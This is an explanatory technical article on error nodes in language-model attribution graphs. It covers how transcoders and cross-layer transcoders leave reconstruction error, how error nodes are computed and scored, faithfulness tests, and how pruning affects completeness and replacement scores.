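# Error nodes in attribution graphs: what the replacement model leaves unexplained

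## What an attribution graph is and why it needs error nodes

An error node is a node in an attribution graph, a diagram researchers use to trace how a language model produced one output from one prompt. It represents what the graph's simplified version of the model failed to reproduce at one layer and one position in the text.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, units that respond to Dallas excite units for Texas, and these, together with units for "capital", excite units that push the output towards "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas units in the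 real model, the Texas units weakened too, as expected from the graph. How well such a graph explains the output depends partly on how much of the computation runs through units that a person can label and how much comes in through error nodes.

### The residual stream and the MLP layers

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then does two things to the vector at each position. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately through a nonlinear function. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two sums:

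x(mid) = x(in) + outputs of the attention heads

x(out) = x(mid) + MLP(x(mid))

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any point it equals the token's embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. The method depends on this because when an MLP layer's output is a vector added to a sum, one can split it into pieces, one of which is the error node, and follow each piece forward separately.

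Splitting an MLP layer's output by neuron leaves no remainder, but the result is hard to interpret because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many seemingly unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, add that, in practice, neurons are often slightly active, so it is hard to say when one is really "on".

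### Features, autoencoders and transcoders

The usual answer is to learn a better set of pieces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that takes a vector of activations from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features, drawn from a dictionary much larger than the vector itself (32 times larger in the work of Dunefsky and colleagues). They give a hypothetical example: in "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might split the activations on "me" into a personal-pronoun feature, an indirect-object feature and a feature for playing sports. The network has two steps:

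z = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + b′

The encoder E computes how active each feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder D holds one output vector per feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these vectors weighted by the activations z. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, a reconstruction term plus a penalty on total feature activity. Activating another feature usually improves the reconstruction but always increases the penalty, so training leaves some error in exchange for having few features to read.

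A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. This difference matters a lot for tracing, because an SAE feature before an MLP layer affects one after it through all of the layer's neurons, and that effect changes with every input. A transcoder replaces the MLP layer, so nothing nonlinear remains between the features. At a single token position, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is fixed after training, so only the activation depends on the prompt.

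Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A feature in a CLT reads from the residual stream at one layer, as before, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for the MLP output of every later layer. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have activations

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where JumpReLU passes a value through if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ collects contributions from all features up to that layer:

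ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The training loss again has two parts. The first is the squared distance ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² between reconstruction and true MLP output, summed over layers. The second is a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum over all features of tanh(c · ‖D‖ · a), where ‖D‖ is the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, a is its activation, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Including ‖D‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

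The CLT lets features write to many layers because models tend to repeat similar features across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to the layer they read from, contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT collapses them all into features at layer 1, which makes the graph much shorter. But the CLT's steps may then differ from the original model's, because the graph no longer shows what the model does at the layers in between.

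It has become less clear whether transcoders are needed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that match the neuron's input and output weights. In late layers, such features account for over half of all feature activity. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the strongest activations of single neurons were also about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. But neurons did noticeably worse when the test included their weaker activations, and they missed fine-grained concepts. For a set of common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Replacing transcoders with neurons also still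 leaves an error, because a readable graph can include only the few dozen most active neurons per token. Without further correction, this error was larger than the variance of the MLP output.

### How far the replacement model falls short

The replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstructions for the original MLP outputs and leaves attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes for two models, a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The error was higher for Haiku, the bigger model, even though its CLT had three times as many features and more of them were active at once. In both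 models the error fell as the CLT grew, but it was still far from zero at these sizes.

Comparing the two models' predictions is a harsher test of the replacement model than the 11.5% error. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest CLT had the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time. The researchers sampled short passages at random from the Pile, a public text collection, leaving out its books, and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes what they call "boring" tokens, many of which a cruder model would presumably also get right, so the match on ordinary text would probably be better than 50%. Even so, a replacement model that picks a different token half the time on moderately hard predictions is a weak basis for claims about the original.

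Small errors compound into large ones. Suppose the reconstruction at layer 5 is slightly off. The residual stream carries that error to every later layer. Attention at layer 6 computes its pattern from slightly wrong vectors, and the layer 6 encoder activates some features that should have stayed inactive and leaves others below their thresholds. The output of layer 6 then contains its own reconstruction error plus the effects of the layer 5 error, and the same thing happens at each later layer. The CLT wasn't trained to correct for this, because its training inputs all came from the original model. As the errors accumulate, the replacement model's internal states look less and less like those inputs.

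Reconstruction error is also an imperfect measure of how well a replacement model matches the original's behavior. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and trained a single linear map to correct the result. Measured by KL divergence, the next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than those of a transcoder-based model, even though their model had substantially higher reconstruction error. Some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently makes little difference to the output. When reconstruction error is 11.5%, the share of the model's behavior left unexplained could therefore be smaller or larger than 11.5%, and it will vary from prompt to prompt.

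### The four kinds of node

The local replacement model makes up the shortfall for a single prompt. To build it, researchers run the original model on that prompt, record its MLP outputs, and add to each reconstruction the difference between the recorded output and the reconstruction. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values from that run. The local replacement model then gives the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the error terms are specific to the input.

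The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Feature nodes, one for each feature that is active at a given token position.
- Error nodes, one for each MLP layer at each token position, holding the true MLP output minus the reconstruction.
- Output nodes, one for each likely next token. The open-source library of Hanna and colleagues takes the ten likeliest, or however many make up 95% of the probability if that is fewer.

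Edges represent direct linear effects. They run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes, so no edge leads into an error node. Ameisen and colleagues remark that error nodes "pop out of nowhere", and this is their most awkward property for a reader of the graph. The reader can always trace a feature's activation back to the nodes that caused it, but can't do this for an error node, even though the missing vector must have had causes earlier in the model.

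Error nodes are also fewer and coarser than features. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a ten-token prompt yields 170 error nodes, compared with roughly 880 active features at the average rate. Each error node combines everything the CLT missed at its location into one vector, which may mix several unrelated concepts with noise. Researchers label a feature by collecting texts on which it is strongly active and looking for what they have in common. They can't do this for an error vector, because it is left over from one particular prompt and there is no recurring unit to collect texts for.

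Without error nodes, the graph would be tidier, but it would describe the plain replacement model, which picks a different word from the original model on half the test prompts. Including them makes the contributions to each feature and output add up to what the original model computed on the prompt. Error nodes also show more precisely how incomplete an explanation is, which Lindsey and colleagues give as a reason for including them. Hanna and colleagues warn that when a large share of the flow through a graph starts at error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

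### Where the error term came from

Error nodes predate transcoder graphs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They wrote each activation vector as x = x̂ + ε(x), the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, and the errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance. They treated ε as part of the model's computation and gave it its own nodes, drawn as triangles beside the rectangles for features. The neuron circuits they built for comparison needed no error term.

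Marks and colleagues also tried removing the error nodes, using sentences where the verb has to agree with a distant subject ("The athlete that the managers like…" calls for "does", not "do"). Removing the error nodes for the residual stream badly damaged the circuit's ability to reproduce the model's performance, but removing those for MLP and attention outputs did less harm. The second result is more relevant to attribution graphs, whose error nodes are for MLP outputs, though it comes from SAEs on a model of 70 million parameters and may not carry over. They also noticed that with better SAEs, less of the total effect ran through error nodes. They suggested this could be used to measure SAE quality, and the graph scores in *Circuit Tracing* work on much the same principle.

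Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders a few months later. Their algorithm starts from one feature, works backwards to whatever contributed most to it, and keeps only the strongest paths. In an appendix, they observe that each node's attribution equals the sum of its incoming edges only if the transcoders make no errors and the graph includes every path. They note that one can account for both transcoder errors and omitted paths by adding error nodes, as Marks and colleagues did.

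Ameisen and colleagues made this a standard part of the method and list error nodes among the differences between their graphs and earlier transcoder graphs. Hanna and colleagues then built the same design into their library, which handles open models of up to 14 billion parameters and returns error nodes alongside the features.

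## Computing the error nodes and checking that the graph adds up

Computing the error nodes for a prompt takes one run of the original model and one application of the transcoder to the activations from that run. Ameisen and colleagues build the local replacement model as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer ℓ and token position, record the MLP layer's input and its output y. Also record the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, which are the numbers the model divides its vectors by to keep their scale steady.
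2. Apply the transcoder to the recorded MLP inputs to get the reconstruction ŷ at every layer and position.
3. Store the error e = y − ŷ for every layer and position.
4. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder, hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, and add each e back as a constant at its own layer and position.

Each error vector has the same dimension as the residual stream and becomes one error node in the graph. For ten tokens, the 18-layer model's graph has 170 error nodes.

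In step 2, the transcoder has to read the original model's activations. If ŷ came from a run of the plain replacement model instead, the stored errors would include corrections for the drift of that model's internal states away from the original's. Adding errors back at the early layers removes this drift, so the corrections at later layers would be wrong.

Adding the error to the reconstruction recovers the output only if the error is defined as output minus reconstruction. An appendix to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes this addition, but its formula defines the error as reconstruction minus output.

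### Why the activations and logits match

The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose that at the start of layer ℓ, the residual stream in the local replacement model equals the original's at every position, and every feature in earlier layers has its recorded activation. This is true at the first layer, where the stream contains only the token embeddings and there are no earlier features. Then, within layer ℓ:

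- Attention applies the recorded patterns to the same vectors as in the original run, so it adds the same output to the stream.
- The MLP input is therefore the same, and the encoder gives the recorded activations a(ℓ).
- The reconstruction depends only on features up to layer ℓ, all of which have their recorded activations, so it equals the recorded ŷ.
- Adding the error gives ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, the original MLP output.

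The residual stream therefore leaves layer ℓ with its original value, and the same argument applies to layer ℓ + 1. After the last layer, the residual stream matches the original model's, and so do the logits (the raw scores for each candidate next token).

The match would hold without freezing anything, because attention would recompute the same patterns from the same vectors. Freezing is for the edges. With attention patterns and normalization denominators held constant, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear, so a feature's input can be split into separate contributions that add up exactly.

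### Edges from an error node

For an error node with vector e and a later feature with encoder vector v, the edge weight is

A = eᵀ J v

where J is the frozen Jacobian. This is the matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the error's location carries through to the feature's location when MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators all stay constant. It is a sum over every route through attention heads and residual connections. A step along the residual stream leaves a vector unchanged. A step through an attention head multiplies it by the attention weight between the two positions and by the head's OV matrix, a fixed linear map that determines what the head copies. In the simplest case, where the only route is the residual stream at one position, the edge weight is the dot product of e and v.

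Edges from token embeddings use the same formula with the embedding in place of e. For a feature, the source vector is its activation times its decoder vector, and a CLT feature has one such term for every layer it writes to before the target. When the target is an output node, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets v to the token's unembedding vector (whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the logit) minus the average unembedding vector. The edge then measures how much a source raises that token's logit relative to the average logit.

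One backward pass computes all the edges into a target. The software places v at the target's location as a gradient, propagates it back through the frozen model, and takes the dot product of the result with each source's vector. Error nodes add little computation because they are never targets and so need no backward passes of their own.

A feature's incoming edges add up to its preactivation, the value that must exceed a threshold for the feature to activate. A numerical check of this sum should account for biases. The transcoders for the Qwen-3 models have learned bias vectors in both the encoder and the decoder, and these contribute constants that don't belong to any of the four kinds of node.

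Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", contains several such edges. One feature in the graph promotes continuations with "DA". Its two strongest inputs are features for "digital" (0.098) and "analyses" (0.083), and the third strongest is the error node for layer 12 at the last token (0.071). The error nodes for layers 13 and 14 at that token add 0.038 and 0.015, while those for layers 10 and 11 each subtract 0.010. A reader can conclude that layer 12 did something at the last token that helped the model towards "DA", but can't tell what.

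The graph also can't show what caused the error. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the error e is a constant in the local replacement model. Changing an earlier feature doesn't change e, so that feature's direct effect on it is zero. This is why Ameisen and colleagues describe error nodes as "bias-like". One could estimate how the missing part of the output depends on earlier layers by differentiating y − ŷ with respect to the layer's input. But that means differentiating through the MLP's neurons, which brings back the nonlinearity that transcoders remove, and the resulting edges would in general no longer add up to the error.

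With a CLT, an error node can also contain corrections for features many layers below. Written out, the error at layer ℓ is

e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ) − [D(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + D(ℓ−1→ℓ) a(ℓ−1)]

The bracket contains what earlier features write at this layer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a layer 2 feature writes 0.4 along some direction at layer 9, where the original MLP wrote nothing along that direction. Unless another feature cancels it, the layer 9 error contains −0.4 along the same direction. For any later feature that reads this direction, the edge from the layer 2 feature includes the false contribution, and the edge from the error node cancels it. So a large error at layer 9 doesn't necessarily mean that the CLT lacks a feature there. With per-layer transcoders, earlier features can't cause errors at layer 9 in this way, because only a layer's own features contribute to its reconstruction.

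### A worked example

Take a model with a two-dimensional residual stream, a single token and one MLP layer, and ignore attention and normalization. The embedding is (0.5, 0). The MLP layer outputs y = (2, −1), and the transcoder reconstructs this as ŷ = (1.7, −0.6), so the error is e = (0.3, −0.4). Two features at the next layer read the resulting stream, (2.5, −1):

| Encoder vector | From embedding | From reconstruction | From error | Total | Error's share |
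|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 5% |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.25 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 2.25 | 24% |

The error vector is the same in both rows and the two encoder vectors are equally long, so only the angle between error and encoder differs. It is about 80 degrees for the first encoder vector and about 10 degrees for the second. A feature with encoder (0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the error, would get nothing from it.

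If the second feature has a threshold of 2, the error also determines whether it fires. Without the error, the feature receives 1.70 and stays inactive, which changes everything downstream of it. Yet the reconstruction is good by the usual measure, since the squared length of e is only 5% of that of y. An error's effect therefore depends on both its size and which later features read the direction it points in.

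### What an exact match doesn't show

The proof holds however poor the transcoder is. A transcoder with no features reconstructs every MLP output as zero, so each error equals the full MLP output. The local replacement model still reproduces every activation and logit, and the edges still add up, but the graph has only embeddings and error nodes leading to the outputs, so it explains nothing about what the MLP layers did. A transcoder with random weights would also pass these checks without explaining the MLP layers. Comparing logits is a good way to find bugs in the code, because any mismatch beyond rounding means something is wrong, but it doesn't measure the quality of the explanation.

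The match also holds for only one prompt, because the errors are specific to that prompt. Even on that prompt, it can fail if someone changes an intermediate activation. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

This matters because people use graphs to predict how the original model would respond to changes, for example that it would be less likely to answer "Austin" if the Texas features were weaker. But the graph describes the local replacement model. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the two models respond to perturbations in the same way.

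At a single layer, one can write down how they come apart. Suppose a perturbation changes the input to an MLP layer. The true output changes by

Δy = Δŷ + Δe

The local replacement model computes Δŷ from its features but holds e constant, so it misses Δe. Its faithfulness at that layer therefore depends on how much the error would have changed, which the size of the error node doesn't show. A large error does little harm to the prediction if the perturbation barely changes that error, and an error that is zero on this prompt may grow quickly when the input changes.

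### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness by applying the same perturbation to the original and replacement models at a single token position. They added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, added a random direction, or changed a feature further upstream. They froze the attention patterns in the original model as well, so differences in attention could not affect the comparison. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get the perturbation's net effect in each model, then compared the two effects.

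One layer after the perturbation, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. For a single pair of vectors with a cosine of 0.8, the normalized squared error is at least 0.36 however the prediction is scaled, so 0.4 suggests that the predicted effects were about the right size and that most of the error came from their direction. Across different layers and perturbations, the cosine for the 10-million-feature CLT ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

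The discrepancies compounded over later layers. Agreement in direction declined gradually, but agreement in size could break down completely, especially in larger CLTs. The researchers suspect that frozen normalization is the cause, since the original model rescales its vectors after a perturbation and the local replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines to CLTs and a lower squared error after one layer, but over several layers errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest ones. A claim that one feature affects another a layer or two later therefore has much better support than a claim about how strongly it affects something ten layers later.

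The researchers also tested whether the graph identifies the right connections. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph (set its activation to zero) in the original model and measured how much downstream features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which sum the strength of all paths from one node to another. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse. For predicting how much an ablation would change the model's next-token probabilities, influence on the output worked better than direct edge weights, which worked better than activation size.

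These results are encouraging, but part of the agreement follows from how the edge weights are computed. If feature A excites B and B excites C, ablating A with attention frozen removes A's decoder vectors from the residual stream, which changes B's input through the same linear map that gave the edge weight. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such an experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm the direct edge from A to B. The real test is whether the effect then reaches C and the output. Some of the 0.72 presumably comes from direct edges, so the graph probably predicts these indirect effects less well than that figure suggests.

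Interventions on particular prompts tend to change the output in the direction the graph predicts, but they often have to be large. On the "DAG" prompt, the researchers set the features for "Group" to the negative of their original activations. The probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and the model gave 85% to "ADA", which fits a graph in which "Group" supplies the G. In such experiments, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero wasn't enough to change the output. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest could plausibly be in the error nodes. An intervention starts from the recorded MLP output, which includes the error, and changes only the contribution of the chosen features, so any part of "Group" that is in the error remains unchanged.

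### How a transcoder can be accurate and still unfaithful

A perfect reconstruction would make every error node zero, but it wouldn't guarantee faithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of a reconstruction that is perfect but unfaithful. The paper is an informal note from Anthropic, and Olah asks readers to treat its results with low confidence, but the example is simple enough to check by hand.

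The model takes a vector x and returns the absolute value of each coordinate, which takes two neurons per coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these units, as it should. Olah then made one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, as 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that fires on p and outputs p:

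p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The features for the first three coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on p. The original model treats p like any other input, so this "datapoint feature" doesn't correspond to anything in the original model. The transcoder learned it because the sparsity penalty favors handling p with one active feature instead of three. Olah found that such features depend roughly on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

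Suppose λ = 1, b = 2, and no other feature is active near p. At p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature's activation is 1, the output is (1, 1, 1, 0, …), and the error is zero. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the original model returns (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …). In the transcoder, p·x falls to 2.9, the activation falls to 0.9, and the output is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …). A graph built at p would have an error node of zero and a single feature that accounts for the whole output. It would imply that the three coordinates depend on one another, although the original model computes each one separately.

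Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP layer's response to small input changes as well as its output. This adds a penalty on the squared difference between the Jacobians of the MLP layer and the transcoder, which can be estimated with little compute using random vectors. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because when a model spreads features over shared neurons, its Jacobian includes side effects that a good transcoder should leave out.

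CLTs can also skip a step in the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a hand-built model with two MLP layers that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. All the error nodes are therefore zero, and the graph shows no second step. But cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the model, which shows that it needs that step.

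The training loss favors such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty depends on the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors, and giving an active feature a second decoder vector as long as the first increases that length by only about 41%. Activating a second feature of the same size would double the penalty.

One commenter replied that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers answered that two circuits can give the same output for every input but compute it differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Someone who wants to know whether a model actually carried out an intermediate calculation needs this stricter standard.

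The evidence that this happens in real language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, whereas the contribution of per-layer transcoder features built up steadily with depth. We would expect both patterns if CLTs skip steps. But some of the concentration in early layers may be legitimate, since CLTs are supposed to merge features that a model merely repeats from layer to layer. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models well enough to distinguish legitimate merging from skipped steps.

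## Measuring how much of a graph rests on error nodes

The simplest measurement is the share of a single feature's input that comes from error nodes. In the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues, the feature that promotes continuations with "DA" has 35 listed inputs, whose absolute weights add up to 1.00. Five of these inputs are the error nodes for layers 10 to 14 at the last token. Their absolute weights add up to 0.144, so about 14% of the feature's listed input comes from error nodes.

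In the same model's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", ten error nodes supply 13.6% of the listed input to a feature for discussions of basketball, almost the same share as for the "DA" feature. On balance, error nodes add 0.104 to the "DA" feature, so whatever the CLT missed helped to activate it, but they subtract 0.050 from the basketball feature, so the missing part reduced its activation.

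The weights in each list add up to 1, even though neither list contains an input weaker than 0.005. The interface therefore seems to rescale the weights of the inputs that remain after pruning, which removes weak nodes. The 14% excludes the pruned inputs, so the share of this feature's input that a reader can't trace is probably larger.

The 14% also excludes indirect input from error nodes. A feature may get little input directly from error nodes but still depend on earlier features that get most of their input from error nodes. To measure how much of a whole graph rests on error nodes, one has to trace the paths back to where they start.

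### Influence

Ameisen and colleagues do this with a quantity called influence, which they compute from the edge weights:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights of the edges into each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. Multiply the entries of A along a path to get the strength of that path, and add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes.

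The matrix A² contains the strengths of all two-edge paths, A³ those of all three-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The graph has no loops, so the series ends at the longest path. If there are several output nodes, the researchers average their rows of B, weighted by the probability of each token.

A node's influence on the output is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each step, the walk moves from a node to one of its inputs, with probability equal to that input's normalized weight. Embeddings and error nodes have no inputs, so every walk ends at one of them.

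### The replacement score and the completeness score

In a hypothetical chain with one embedding, two features and an output, the output gets 0.8 of its input from feature 2 and 0.2 from an error node. Feature 2 gets 0.7 from feature 1 and 0.3 from an error node. Feature 1 gets 0.9 from the embedding and 0.1 from an error node.

| Node | Influence on output | Share of input from error | Product |
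|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 (by definition) | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Feature 2 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.240 |
| Feature 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Total | 2.36 | | 0.496 |

The replacement score is the share of path strength into the output that starts at embeddings rather than at error nodes. In this example, only one path starts at the embedding, and its strength is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. The other 0.496 starts at error nodes.

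The completeness score is the share of input edges that don't come from error nodes, with each edge weighted by the influence of the node it enters. In the chain this is (0.8 + 0.56 + 0.504) / 2.36 = 1.864 / 2.36, or 0.79.

The scores differ because a path counts towards replacement only if it avoids error nodes at every step, whereas completeness gives what Ameisen and colleagues call "partial credit" for each step that does. In terms of the random walk, replacement is the probability of reaching an embedding, and completeness is the probability that a typical step doesn't land on an error node. It follows that

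1 − replacement = n × (1 − completeness)

where n is the average number of steps in a walk, 2.36 in the chain. Depth therefore lowers one score and not the other. If every node in a chain gets 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.90 however long the chain is. Replacement is 0.73 after three steps and 0.48 after seven.

Software can give a different completeness score from the published definition. Embeddings and error nodes have no input edges, so the definition leaves them out of the score. But a program that computes one minus the error share for every node would give each of them a 1. These nodes' combined influence is always 1, so the chain's completeness would rise to 2.864 / 3.36, or 0.85. Even a transcoder with no features would get at least 0.5. Users of circuit-tracer or another library can check which version it uses by running the chain through its scoring function.

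### Comparing cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each transcoder has 10 million features. The last column follows from the formula above and is not in their paper.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Implied average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| PLT | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.9 |

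At each step, the CLT graph loses about as much to error nodes as the PLT graph, 20% compared with 22%. Their replacement scores differ greatly mostly because the PLT graph has more steps. If the PLT graph had the CLT's completeness but kept its own number of steps, its replacement score would rise only from 0.37 to about 0.43. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from embedding to output was also longer with the PLTs, at 3.7 edges compared with 2.3 for the CLT.

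The table also suggests that the researchers used a version of completeness that doesn't give embeddings and error nodes a perfect score of 1. If it did, the CLT's scores would imply an average of about one step, which would leave almost no room for features between the prompt and the output. The researchers don't say whether they computed these scores before or after pruning, so it is safer to compare the two rows with each other than with scores from other papers.

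The shorter paths are an advantage when they come from merging the copies of a repeated feature, because one missing copy then can't break the chain. But a CLT can also shorten its paths by skipping a real step of the computation, and this raises its replacement score too. The CLT in the hand-built XOR model would get a perfect 1 on both scores. A higher replacement score is therefore weak evidence that CLT graphs are closer to what the model does.

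The advantage of CLTs over PLTs is fairly consistent. On 260 short passages, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved both scores the most, while adding features gave large but diminishing returns. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained both types on GPT-2, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, in a joint replication by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. The CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, though the PLTs were not dramatically worse.

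The same replication showed that one can't infer the replacement score from simpler measures. PLTs with an added linear connection from input to output had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but no better replacement scores. Training the transcoders further on the model's final predictions brought the replacement model's output closer to the original's but didn't improve the score either. So a paper that reports only reconstruction error or how closely the predictions match doesn't show how much of its graphs starts at error nodes.

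### Pruning

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so people nearly always read a pruned one. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues ranks all nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its normalized weight times the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The command-line tool for Hanna and colleagues' library uses the same thresholds by default.

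Ameisen and colleagues count removed nodes as error when they score a pruned graph. Removing feature 1 from the chain leaves all of feature 2's input unexplained, so completeness falls from 0.79 to 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.44. Replacement falls from 0.504 to zero because no path from the embedding reaches the output any more.

The researchers published completeness scores for one acronym prompt at four node thresholds:

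| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut, from 236 nodes to 137, removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 4 points. Cutting from 55 nodes to 27 removes only 28 but lowers completeness by 12 points. The researchers chose the default by hand as a compromise, and they call it arbitrary.

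At the default threshold, completeness is 0.70, so 30% of the weighted input is unexplained, mostly because of pruning rather than the transcoder. When removed nodes count as error, putting one back can never lower completeness, so the unpruned graph must score at least 0.87. Pruning therefore accounts for at least 17 of the 30 missing points, which a reader can recover by raising the threshold. The rest may come from true error nodes, which stay unexplained at any threshold. A pruned score should always be reported with the unpruned one, because readers can't separate these two sources from the pruned score alone.

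Pruning can also remove error nodes, since the published pseudocode makes no exception for them. In the chain, feature 2, feature 1 and the embedding together hold 79% of the total influence. The default threshold keeps these three and removes all three error nodes. The pruned graph would then show an unbroken line from the prompt to the output, even though half of the path strength starts at error nodes. In a real graph, pruning could remove hundreds of weak error nodes in the same way, so counting the visible ones is a poor substitute for the scores.

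The replacement score for a graph of a given size also depends on how many features the transcoder activates before pruning. A very sparse transcoder gives a small graph directly, while a less sparse one needs more pruning. In the joint replication by Lindsey and colleagues, neither extreme gave the best score. They recommend using a transcoder with roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

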